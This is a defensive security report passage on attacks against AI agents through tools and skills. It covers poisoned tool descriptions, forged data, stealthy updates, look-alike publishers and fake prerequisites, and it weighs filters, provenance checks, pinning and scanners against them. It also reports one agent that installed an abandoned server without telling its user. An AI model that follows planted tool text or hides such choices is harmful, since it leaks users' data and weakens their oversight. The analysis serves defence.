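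These results mostly concern orders in web pages, documents and tool results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, compared this kind of attack with others by running 2,000 attacks of 12 types on ten models, using working tools. The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. The results for GPT-5, which is now an old model, varied enormously with the type of attack:

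| Attack | Success against GPT-5 | Average for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's result poses as the user and gives an order | 0.33% | 45.69% |
| A tool's result poses as an error message and gives an order | 1.31% | 39.21% |
| A tool's description gives an order | 48.85% | 20.21% |
| A tool has an input field it doesn't need | 98.75% | 76.50% |

GPT-5 ignored almost every instruction in a tool's result, but it followed about half of those in descriptions and nearly always filled in the unneeded input field. Attacks on GPT-5 that combined a promotional description with an instruction in the tool's result succeeded at most 1.25% of the time, while those that combined one with an unneeded input field succeeded 86.25% of the time.

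The input field result may overstate the danger, because the paper's example asks for the name of the language model, which an agent has little reason to protect. The result is still relevant to the sales agent, which would send the report to the formatter through an input field.

Choi, Kim and colleagues measured the difference between false orders and false facts more directly in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). In their attacks, an outsider writes text that the agent mistakes for information generated by a trusted system, such as the name of a comment's author. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to apply a fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The outsider forges a comment in which the maintainer seems to recommend a command, and the agent runs it. The agent is doing what the developer asked, but it is wrong about who wrote the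 advice. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

Planted orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts against agents using GPT-5.2 in the same simulated workplaces, while false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, flagged 326 of the planted orders but none of the false data. The tools in these tests were honest, so the percentages don't apply to malicious tools, but the tests show that a model can become very good at rejecting orders and still believe false facts.

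According to Google's WebMCP guidance, the probabilistic nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Google explains that a model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing that firmly separates them. A future model might resist instructions in tool descriptions so reliably that the lack of a guarantee hardly matters in practice. Even then, it would have to read a tool's description to find out what the tool does, so a false description could still mislead it.

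### Honest tools make the same claims

The company's security team can truthfully describe its stamping tool as a mandatory step. A filter that blocks such claims to stop the formatter's maker from making them would also block the stamping tool.

Hermon and colleagues measured what models lose when they resist text that looks like an instruction. Most tests record only whether a model obeyed the planted text, so a model that handles the text correctly gets the same score as one that ignores it. Their 1,168 examples are designed so that each behaviour produces a different answer. In one, the model has to list the universities named in a document that contains a planted question about Stanford. A model that answers the question has obeyed it, one that includes Stanford in the list has correctly treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

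They define security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore the text. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both:

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
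| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

In the tool-use test, the three models that never obeyed planted text had fidelity scores of only 53.2% to 72.6%. Undefended Llama models scored lower, at 40.9% and 44.0%, so defences can't be the only reason agents drop content from tool results.

Better training can recover some of the lost content. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further to prefer treating suspicious text as data over ignoring it. On document editing, which they left out of this training, the model kept the text as data in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. The trade-off therefore comes partly from how developers have trained their defences.

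Hermon and colleagues argue that some vulnerability to injection will remain, because the same sentence can need different treatment in different tasks. If a product review contains an instruction to call the product terrible, a translator should translate the instruction, while a summariser should not let it affect the summary.

They also derive a rule for deciding whether to block an ambiguous text. Let p be the probability that the text is hostile. Blocking it is the cheaper choice on average when:

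p > cost of blocking honest text ÷ (cost of blocking honest text + cost of letting hostile text through)

Suppose blocking an honest tool costs the company $100 in lost time and a leaked report costs $4,900. The threshold is 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%. If 1% of tools are malicious and a tool's wording doesn't indicate whether it is malicious, p is 1% for both the stamping tool and the formatter, so the rule allows both. If a leak cost $19,900, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and the rule would block both. No choice of costs makes the rule block only the formatter.

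False alarms can also disrupt work when the text contains no instructions. Liu ran the detectors at their default settings on harmless results from AgentDojo's tools. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. The Horizon-Labs detector and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of these results, so a company can avoid most of these mistakes by choosing its detector carefully. Text that contains instructions, such as the stamping tool's description, is harder to classify.

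### Comparing the claim with the task

A more sophisticated check could ignore the wording and test whether the agent's next step makes sense for the user's task. Google built such a check into Chrome's browsing agent. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vets the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content, so a web page can't influence it directly.

A check like this should work well against some attacks. If hidden instructions made the sales agent send its report to an unknown address, the critic could detect that the user had named the managers as recipients. But formatting the report before sending it fits the user's request. Google's guidance suggests that critics should also allow personal data into a call only when the tool strictly needs it. That might stop the formatter from collecting the managers' addresses, but not the report itself, which any formatter needs.

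Choi and colleagues tested a similar check, AlignmentCheck, on their false-data attacks. It approved 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person, but it identified the false data as the reason for only one of those referrals. The attacks' success rate fell only from 49.1% to 45.4%. The check compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and in these attacks they matched.

Checking a tool's result against the user's task does not always catch more planted instructions than a dedicated detector does. Liu asked two general-purpose models whether a tool's result was meant to make the agent do something its user had not requested. They caught between 54% and 78% of the planted instructions on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

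Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a detector that looks for risky behaviour in an agent's interactions with its tools. It cut the average success rate of their attacks from 40.35% to 28.69%, but also cut the share of user tasks completed from 56.50% to 48.91%. With GPT-5, attack success fell by about four percentage points and task completion by about 14. One reason for the lost tasks, according to the paper, is that if a detector removes an input the malicious tool requires, the call fails, and the user's task may fail with it.

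A checker could instead test whether the agent can do its task without the extra tool, which would be a reason to reject the formatter. This test would still be hard to apply if the formatter's description included the claim that the email system rejects unformatted reports, because the checker can't verify that from the user's request or the description.

### What the text cannot settle

For most claims a toolmaker might make, the evidence that would settle the matter lies somewhere other than the description:

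| Claim about the formatter | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It formats reports without changing the figures | Comparing its output with the original report |
| The email system rejects unformatted reports | Sending an unformatted report to a test address |
| It does not keep a copy | The code running on its server, and what the server does with the data |
| The company's security team requires it | Confirmation from the security team |

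A detector could compare a tool's description with its code, as some scanners already do, and flag a report formatter whose code sends the reports elsewhere. This can expose some false claims, but only when the code is available, which it usually isn't for a tool on a remote server.

Even when a tool's code is available, it may contain nothing malicious. Jia and colleagues tested MCPScan on tools with harmless code. The entire attack was in the tools' names and descriptions, so the scanner's code analysis had nothing to find. An agent can send confidential data to a tool whose code does nothing suspicious, and the harm depends on what the operator does with the data.

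Checking a tool description's claims against the tool's code or test results can be a good defence, but it relies on evidence from outside the description. Its success doesn't show that a better reading of the description would have worked.

Choi and colleagues also tried defences that rely less on judging whether a text is suspicious. The percentages below are for the same GPT-5.2 agents:

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
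|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields, which an outsider can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits the agent's actions by rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL's strict mode, which tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes and Progent cut the attacker's success by two-fifths to just over half, but lowered task completion by three to five percentage points. Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it prevented the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work. Choi and colleagues say that writing complete rules would be much harder for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

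### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1% of the tools in a catalogue are malicious, and that a filter never flags an honest one. If every malicious description contained crude orders that the filter always caught, every tool that passed would be honest. If every malicious description were as refined as those in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, and the filter caught 4.25% of them, as the best detector did on one collection in that paper, 0.96% of the tools that passed would be malicious. If half the attacks were crude and half refined, the figure would be about 0.48%.

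How much a filter should reassure the company therefore depends on which attackers are using the catalogue, and the company can't learn that from the filter. Attackers are also likely to abandon crude wording as filters become common, since such wording gains them so little.

Filtering helps against one class of attack, in which text tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. Passing the filter is only weak evidence that a tool is honest.

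## Provenance: who made the tool, and is it still the same one

A tool's wording can't show whether the tool is honest, so the company needs evidence that the maker can't simply write into the description. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who published a tool and whether it is still the version that the user approved. For the report formatter, the company would want to know:

- who published it
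- whether the code that runs matches the source code that the publisher shows
- whether it has changed since the company approved it
- whether the publisher is honest.

Provenance checks can at best establish who published a tool, whether it matches its source code and whether it has changed. They can't establish that the publisher is honest, because a malicious publisher can use a real name, release the real code and never alter it. The checks are still useful because they stop an attacker from posing as another company or secretly replacing the tool later.

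### Verified publisher names

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry ties each server's name to a verified account or domain. At the end of November 2026 it was still in preview, and according to the MCP documentation, the project might still reset the registry's data.

A publisher who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can use only names that begin with "io.github.alice". To publish under an organisation's name, a person now has to be one of its owners, because otherwise any member could overwrite the organisation's servers. A company can also use its web domain:

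1. The publisher creates two linked keys, one private and one public.
2. The publisher places the public key in the domain's public records or in a file on its website.
3. At login, the publisher's software signs the current time with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key, checks the signature and allows names that begin with that domain.

The formatter's maker can do all this with their own domain and receive a genuine verified name. The check does stop the maker from publishing under the email provider's domain. That helps against an attacker who wants to imitate the company's email tool, but not against one who is content to be an unknown formatting business.

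Ownership checks do not stop look-alike names. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* notes that such names remain a problem in the official registry despite its login rules. In July 2026, an attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool, by setting up a GitHub organisation called "getpaperclipai", while the real one is "paperclipai". The attacker did control that account, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, so an ownership check would have found nothing wrong, and users had to know the right name already to spot the fake.

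A verified domain can also change hands. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey by OX Security, which sells software security products. More than 2% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Anyone who bought one could impersonate the old server to any agent that still had its address.

Before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped an ownership check whenever the site hosting a packaged program refused to answer because of too many requests, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026). A publisher could then list someone else's program under their own name.

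Marketplaces don't reliably inspect what they list. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports that researchers submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and 9 failed to block it.

### Signed tool definitions

When a publisher logs in to the registry, it signs only a timestamp, so the signature doesn't protect the tool's description. Signing the tool definition would protect it. The publisher's software uses a private key to compute a signature from the tool's name, description and input fields. The host program checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone without the private key has changed even one character.

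*ETDI* (2025) proposes signing MCP tool definitions to defend against changes made after approval and against tool squatting, in which an attacker takes the name of a legitimate tool. It also uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting limited access between online services, and adds an identity provider, a service that verifies identities. The host program could then check a tool's identity and permissions through a central service instead of managing every publisher's key itself. The scheme would protect users only if both toolmakers and host programs adopted it.

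A signature would stop outsiders from altering the formatter's description on its way to the agent. But the formatter's maker holds the private key and can sign a new description. To catch that change, the host program also has to keep a record of which version the company approved.

### Matching the running code to its source

Even if the formatter's maker publishes its source code and the company's programmers find nothing wrong with it, they still don't know that the formatter they install was built from that code. A build service can solve this by signing a statement that it built a particular package from a particular version of the source. The company can also build the formatter from source on its own.

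The attacker who imitated Paperclip showed that a package may not match its public source code even when the upload is verifiable. The attacker published a harmless-looking program on GitHub, along with an automated workflow that sent a package to PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software. The workflow identified itself to PyPI through OIDC, a login standard that let it publish without a password. But it fetched and published a credential-stealing file that the attacker had uploaded by hand, instead of building the package from the visible source.

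Anyone who traced the package back to its project would therefore have found the right project, but the code there would not have matched the code in the package. Zenity Labs reports that a security researcher caught the package within an hour. A buyer who relies on a verified upload should also check that the workflow builds the package from the project's source code.

### Pinning a description

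Pinning means recording exactly which version a user approved and refusing any other. The usual method relies on a hash, a short string that a program computes from a text or file. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can produce a different text that matches it. For the formatter's description, pinning could work like this:

1. When the company approves the formatter, the host program computes a hash of its name, description, input fields and labels.
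2. It stores the hash with the approval.
3. Whenever the server lists its tools, the host program computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. If they differ, it withholds the formatter until a person has seen the old and new versions.

The comparison has to come before the agent reads the new text, because a poisoned description can work even if the agent never calls the tool. Pinning would then catch a formatter that was harmless for a month before it gained hidden instructions or an extra field for the managers' addresses.

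Host programs don't necessarily do this. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, writes that the default flow doesn't prompt the user again when a remote server revises its descriptions. Totten works for Zuplo, which sells a gateway between agents and MCP servers. Totten acknowledges that in June 2026 the gateway did not yet pin descriptions automatically either.

### Pinning code

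The company can pin code in a similar way if it runs the formatter on its own machines. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), citing an analysis by Noma Security, reports that many MCP servers use a setting that fetches the latest version every time an agent loads them. Fixing a version number helps, but it may pin much less than it seems to.

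James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found that an MCP server in the company's lab had run with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks, although its configuration named one exact release of the server throughout. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), the program that launched the server ignored the project's list of approved packages and fetched current ones from the public catalogue whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption. Attackers sometimes control a popular package for only minutes or hours, but an installation that rebuilds itself every couple of days has many chances to pick up a bad release.

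Corelight then froze five servers. It installed each one once, from a list that recorded the hash of every package, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and their packages matched the original list every time. But frozen software gets old. In one server, 40 packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them affected security. A company that freezes the formatter has to watch for known flaws and update it deliberately. Lagermann's team reviews its own servers every night.

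Pinning also fails if the program that installs the code doesn't check what it receives. Marketplaces for coding agents often record the exact version of a plugin that a reviewer approved. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved version but didn't verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make them install different code while the record still looked correct. AIR, which sells a competing marketplace, says only a fix in the agents fully restores the guarantee. A company that pins its formatter therefore also needs an up-to-date agent.

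### A description can stay the same while the tool changes

A hash of a tool's description detects only changes to that description. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*, study what they call a stealthy update. The attacker publishes a tool that works properly until users trust it, then changes what the server returns. The name and description do not change, so comparing hashes reveals no difference.

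They tested the idea with four simulated tools, which looked up weather, products, travel bookings and shipments. The altered results contained text that an attacking model had refined to make the agent recommend a fraudulent link or send out private data. Without defences, the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, while hand-written versions succeeded at most 45% of the time. According to the paper's summary, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against four defences, but in the detailed results the rates were 36% and 49% for the two data-theft tools under one defence, and 61% to 100% for the other 14 combinations of tool and defence.

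These experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, so the rates are probably too high for a current agent. But the formatter's maker doesn't need the agent to obey anything. The server can start copying or altering the reports, and a description hash would not detect that.

One extra line of code in an MCP server for the email service Postmark blind-copied the attacker on every email that agents sent through it, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm*. The server still delivered the emails, so calling it an email tool would still have been accurate.

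### Skills with moving parts

A skill seems easier to pin than an MCP server because it is usually a set of files that don't change until someone updates them, a point Noma Security makes in comparing the two. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show the limits of this protection.

In June, AIR built a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a real Google tool. The skill's files contained nothing harmful, but they directed the agent to setup instructions at a web address that looked like Google's and belonged to AIR. At first, the address led to the genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR also got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, which made it seem trustworthy. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page at that address to instruct agents to download and run a script.

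The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents (The Hacker News, 2026), but nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is much better established. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraced it from public GitHub records and concluded that the only thing wrong with the skill was the address it pointed to. The rest was what a careful author would write about a new and changing product.

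A hash of AIR's skill would have been the same before and after the change, because the part that changed was on a website. To pin a skill like this, the company would have to save a copy of every page the skill points to and make the agent read the copies. The formatter's maker could use the same trick by writing a description or result that refers the agent to an outside page of formatting rules.

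In the Paperclip case, the skills themselves changed. The attacker copied the real Paperclip project, including its useful skills, and the copies appeared on the marketplace skills.sh:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker creates the look-alike organisation and copies the project |
| July 5 | The marketplace shows the first installs, 2,264 for one skill, while the skills are still clean |
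| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the six skills show 46,600 installs |
| August 2 | The marketplace and GitHub remove the skills, within 12 hours of a report by Zenity Labs |

The skills showed more than 1.7 million installs when they were removed. This total is not a count of separate users, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. The malicious instructions were in a secondary setup document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip.

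Someone who copied a skill on July 5 and never updated it would have kept the clean version. The people most at risk installed it later and saw a listing that had become popular before the attack. Because an install count is tied to a skill's name rather than its version, approval should apply only to a specific version. Removing the listing didn't remove the malicious copies from users' computers, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says users have to delete them by hand.

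Researchers spotted the same attacker's two malicious Python packages within two hours and one hour, respectively, while the malicious skills lasted 22 days. The comparison involves one attacker and a handful of packages, but it suggests that people monitored the older Python catalogue far more closely.

### Why a remote server is harder to pin

When the formatter runs on its maker's server, the company never holds a copy of the code. StackOne, a company that sells integration software, notes that the registry's record for a remote server contains only a web address for the agent to connect to, with no package behind it. The company can therefore learn much less:

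| | Formatter installed as a package | Formatter on the maker's server |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | The registry can verify the account or domain | The registry can verify the account or domain |
| Does the code match the source? | The company can build it from source and compare | Nobody outside can check |
| Has it changed? | The company can compare the hash of every file | The company can compare the description and test the results |
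| Is the publisher honest? | The company can read the code, but not the publisher's intentions | The company has only the publisher's reputation and promises |

An installed package can still contact a remote server, and then the second column applies to whatever happens there. For example, a formatter could be a small program that sends each report to its maker's server for processing. Freezing that program would not prevent changes on the server, where almost everything that matters happens.

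The company can ask an outside auditor to inspect the server or require the operator by contract to announce changes. However, an audit covers the server only as it was on the day of the inspection, and the contract depends on the operator complying. For a job as simple as tidying a report, it is probably easier to choose a formatter that runs locally and needs no internet connection.

### Asking again after a change

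Once the host program detects a change, a person has to decide whether to accept it, and people who are asked too often will soon approve changes without looking. Corelight's server went through 15 sets of packages in five weeks, or one change every two and a half days. If the host program asked about each one, a company with ten such servers would face about four questions a day, nearly all about routine updates.

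Tool descriptions presumably change less often than supporting packages, so employees are more likely to answer properly when asked about a changed description. Showing the old and new versions side by side also helps. An employee can then easily spot a new field for recipients' addresses in the formatter and ask why a layout tool needs it. A change in wording is harder to judge, for the same reasons that filters struggle with persuasive descriptions.

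### Tying a web tool to its site

When a web page offers a tool, there may be no installed version to pin. The browser can instead tie the tool's name to the site that registered it, as in Lee and colleagues' test, and treat the same name from another site as a different tool.

The binding has to record where the script came from as well as which page it ran on. Browsers normally give an advertiser's script the same rights as the page that loads it, so a tool the script adds could otherwise appear to belong to the site. If the sales agent visited a page where an advertiser had added a report formatter under a new name, a correct binding would identify the advertiser as the source but wouldn't stop the agent from calling the tool, so the host program would also need a rule about whose tools the agent may use.

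### Tools that were never clean

Watching for changes assumes that the approved version was good. OX Security examined 542,207 open source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills and packages on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript software. Infosecurity Magazine reported these findings:

- OX Security could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.
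- 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, so outsiders could not verify the code.
- 82% were malicious in the first version that OX Security observed.

The 82% must refer to the MCP servers that OX Security flagged, since most MCP servers would be malicious if it referred to all of them. The magazine doesn't make clear whether the other two percentages cover all servers or only flagged ones. If they cover only flagged servers, they can't show how hard it is to trace an ordinary tool. OX Security decided which servers to flag, and it sells products that address these problems.

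If the 82% is roughly right, even a perfect monitor that compared every later version with the first would have caught at most 18% of the flagged servers. The true share of servers that were malicious from the start could be lower than 82%, because a server that turned malicious in June, before the survey began, would look malicious from its first observed version. Servers that turn malicious later may also be harder to find, especially when the change happens unseen on a remote machine, so fewer of them would be flagged.

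*Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and started stealing data from Windows computers before the agent had called any tool. Pinning one of these servers to its first version would not have protected users, because that version already contained the malware.

The same would be true of a formatter that had copied reports since its first Monday. Its publisher could have a verified name, and its description might never change. The company would have to catch the problem before approval, by testing the tool and examining its code, or limit what the formatter receives.

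### Tools that nobody maintains

An unchanged tool from a genuine and honest publisher can also be dangerous. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, described a pattern it calls MCPhantom, in which coding agents install abandoned MCP servers, meaning ones their makers no longer support. It studied real sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the server by name. Every session studied involved an abandoned server, so these percentages don't measure how often agents choose one.

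In one example, a user wanted a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an older one that Anthropic had published as a reference and later archived. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in such reference servers, and the maintainers said they would not fix the worst one because they had archived that server in May 2025. The abandoned packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. Glow Labs had not seen any attacker use the flaws.

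These servers would pass every provenance check, because a well-known company published them and the code matches its source and will never change. An agent may also find a warning and ignore it. In one session, the agent checked the package, learned that its makers had abandoned it, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Glow Labs suggests that companies approve one server for each service and check whether its makers still maintain it. Without an approved list, if someone on the sales team asked the agent to find a report formatter, the model might recall an old product that has since lost its maintainer or its domain. With the list, the agent can use only a formatter from a publisher the company has decided to trust.

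## Tool vetting: what checks before use can and cannot show

Tool vetting means examining a tool's text, code and behaviour before agents may use it. A list of approved tools is only as reliable as this vetting. The company's programmers could vet the report formatter themselves, or the company could rely on a security firm's scanner, the marketplace that lists the formatter, or the employee who clicks "allow" when the agent asks to use it.

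### Six kinds of check

| Check | What it observes | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the code | Suspicious patterns in the tool's files, such as code that reads passwords | Code on a remote server, and harmful code that looks ordinary | The scanner's operator, plus honest makers whose tools it wrongly flags |
| Running the tool in isolation | The files it opens and the servers it contacts | Behaviour that waits for a date, an unusual input or a longer session | The tester, who needs a safe environment and realistic data |
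| Comparing behaviour with description | Anything the tool does that its maker didn't mention | Harm that fits the description, such as keeping data the tool openly receives | The tester, who needs the code or a test run |
| Human review | Whether a tool for this job has any reason to behave this way | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read | Skilled staff, again after every update |
| Marketplace review | Depends on the marketplace, from an automatic scan to a reading of the code | Often anything that changes after listing | The marketplace, and users who overestimate the review |
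| Approval prompt | The tool's name and perhaps the inputs of one call | The code, and anything that ran before the prompt appeared | The user, at every prompt |

Suppose the company's programmers run the formatter in an isolated environment, give it a made-up sales report and record its network traffic. If the formatter claims to work offline but contacts a server, they have good reason to reject it. If its description says that its maker's server does the formatting, they will expect the traffic, and they can't tell from it whether the server keeps a copy of the report. Test runs are therefore most informative for tools that have no need to go online.

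### How scanners did on MalTool's tools

Code scanning is the cheapest of these checks for most buyers, and *MalTool* measured it on a large scale. The study covers 13 malicious behaviours. Five threaten confidentiality, for example by sending the agent's data to an attacker or misusing stored passwords. Four threaten integrity, for example by deleting files or planting false records in the agent's memory. The other four slow the agent or make it unusable, for example by encrypting its files.

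The researchers had coding models write 100 tools for each behaviour, then inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public MCP catalogues. With commercial models, each malicious tool cost one to three cents. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them still did their advertised job, so someone who checked only that the tools worked would have accepted all 130.

They tested six scanners on the malicious tools and on 1,147 repositories of honest ones. The paper breaks the results down by behaviour and by type of honest tool. Averaged, they come to:

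| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.7% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Semgrep | 57% | 17% |
| Bandit | 14% | 63% |
| All six, counting a flag from any of them | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, almost never raised an alarm. Bandit, which looks for insecure coding practices, flagged most of the benign repositories. Two of the researchers read 200 of the benign tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

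The paper reports an accuracy of 81.4% for the six scanners combined, the highest in the test. However, about 86% of the items used to calculate that figure were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. If 1% of the tools in a catalogue were malicious, a company that rejected every tool flagged by any of the six scanners would reject about two-thirds of the harmless ones. Only about one in 70 of the rejected tools would be malicious.

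Some results were better than the averages. Cisco's scanner caught 86% of the altered tools that sent their inputs to an outside server, as a dishonest formatter would. The scanner would be a sensible first check on a formatter that the company installs as a package. A formatter that openly runs on a remote server would be harder to judge, because it has to receive the report to format it.

In one respect, these tests probably overstate how well the scanners work. The researchers made the malicious code run every time the agent called the tool, and they did not refine it against any scanner. An attacker could make the code run only on some calls and revise it to evade scanners. Still, a scanner that fails against a patient attacker may stop a careless one.

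Scanners also struggle when a tool's code is harmless and only its description is poisoned. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools*, built such tools automatically from three popular MCP packages. The scanner MCP-Scan detected about 11% of them, and Tencent's scanner detected about 23%.

*MalTool* recommends comparing a tool's description with its code, and a study of malicious skills offers some support for this advice.

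### Counting malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They decided which were malicious in four steps:

1. They searched the skills' instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys.
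3. They found suspicious activity in 762 of them, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside server.
4. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills made up 0.16% of the collection, and more than half came from a single attacker. The registries removed them all after Liu and colleagues reported them. Of the 157, 115 did something their public descriptions gave no hint of. One was described as a calculator but gave the attacker control of the user's computer. Comparing behaviour with description would therefore have exposed most of these skills. However, the reviewers used the same comparison to decide which skills were malicious, so it might expose a smaller share of the malicious skills they missed.

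The figure of 157 is a minimum. Liu and colleagues sampled 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93% contained triggers that never fired during the 60 seconds. They do not establish how many of these triggers were hostile. If one in ten were, the registries would have held more than three times as many malicious skills as the 157.

Other studies report shares from 0.06% to nearly half. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanners, audited 3,984 skills in February. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared the scanners that marketplaces use, drawing on 238,180 skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) searched 134,934 skills from three marketplaces with an automatic detector, and people then reviewed a sample of those it flagged. Much of the difference lies in what each study counted:

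| Source of the figure | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners on the marketplace ClawHub, in Holzbauer and colleagues | Anything flagged as suspicious | 46.8% |
| Snyk | Security weaknesses, including careless ones | 36.8% |
| Snyk | Critical flaws | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Malicious skills that conceal their purpose | 0.06% |

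The headline of Snyk's audit reports 1,467 "malicious payloads". That is 36.8% of the 3,984 skills in the sample, the same share that Holzbauer and colleagues say had weaknesses such as an access key left in a file. The headline therefore seems to count careless mistakes as malicious payloads. *Third-Party Claude Skills Could Backdoor Your Code*, an article summarising the audit, puts the number of confirmed malicious payloads at 76, or about 2% of the sample.

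Holzbauer and colleagues also found that scanners seldom agree on which skills to flag. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills on the marketplace skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

They then checked whether each of 2,887 flagged skills fitted the GitHub project around it, which cost less than one cent per skill. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers read 18 of the flagged projects and judged all harmless. The result suggests that most alarms are false, but it leaves out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding project to compare them with. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software, counted 386 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026.

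*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most from a few large campaigns. Of these, 607 (86%) offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The false claim that a step is necessary, which worked on agents in laboratory tests, is therefore also common in real attacks. In the study's tests on a larger set that included generated examples, Snyk's Agent Scan caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills.

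A count of malicious skills also leaves out skills with harmless content that can still be risky because they give the agent too much authority. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats this risk as separate from maliciousness. It cites an analysis of 473 popular skills, most of which could be set up in a way that led them to carry out a malicious action.

### TrojanPony

The security company AIR documented a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which ran from July to November 2026. The campaign shows how a malicious skill can pass several checks at once.

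Between July 26 and August 1, one GitHub account published altered copies of popular skills for coding agents, according to the Turkish software site Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*. The attackers advertised the copies, which had names such as ponytail-improved, humanizer-cli and ratchet, as enhanced versions. The copies still did what the originals did, but on Windows computers they also installed MopsStealer, a program that fetches further software to steal passwords. Ponytail-improved ran its malicious code during installation, while another copy, agents-council, ran it every time the agent used the skill.

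On November 26, AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware:

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies of the fake skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI, and copies of it | 51 |
| Genuine projects that an attacker altered with a developer's stolen access key | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

These are repositories, and the number of infected computers is unknown. The attacker's GitHub account had been deleted by then, but the copies under other accounts remained.

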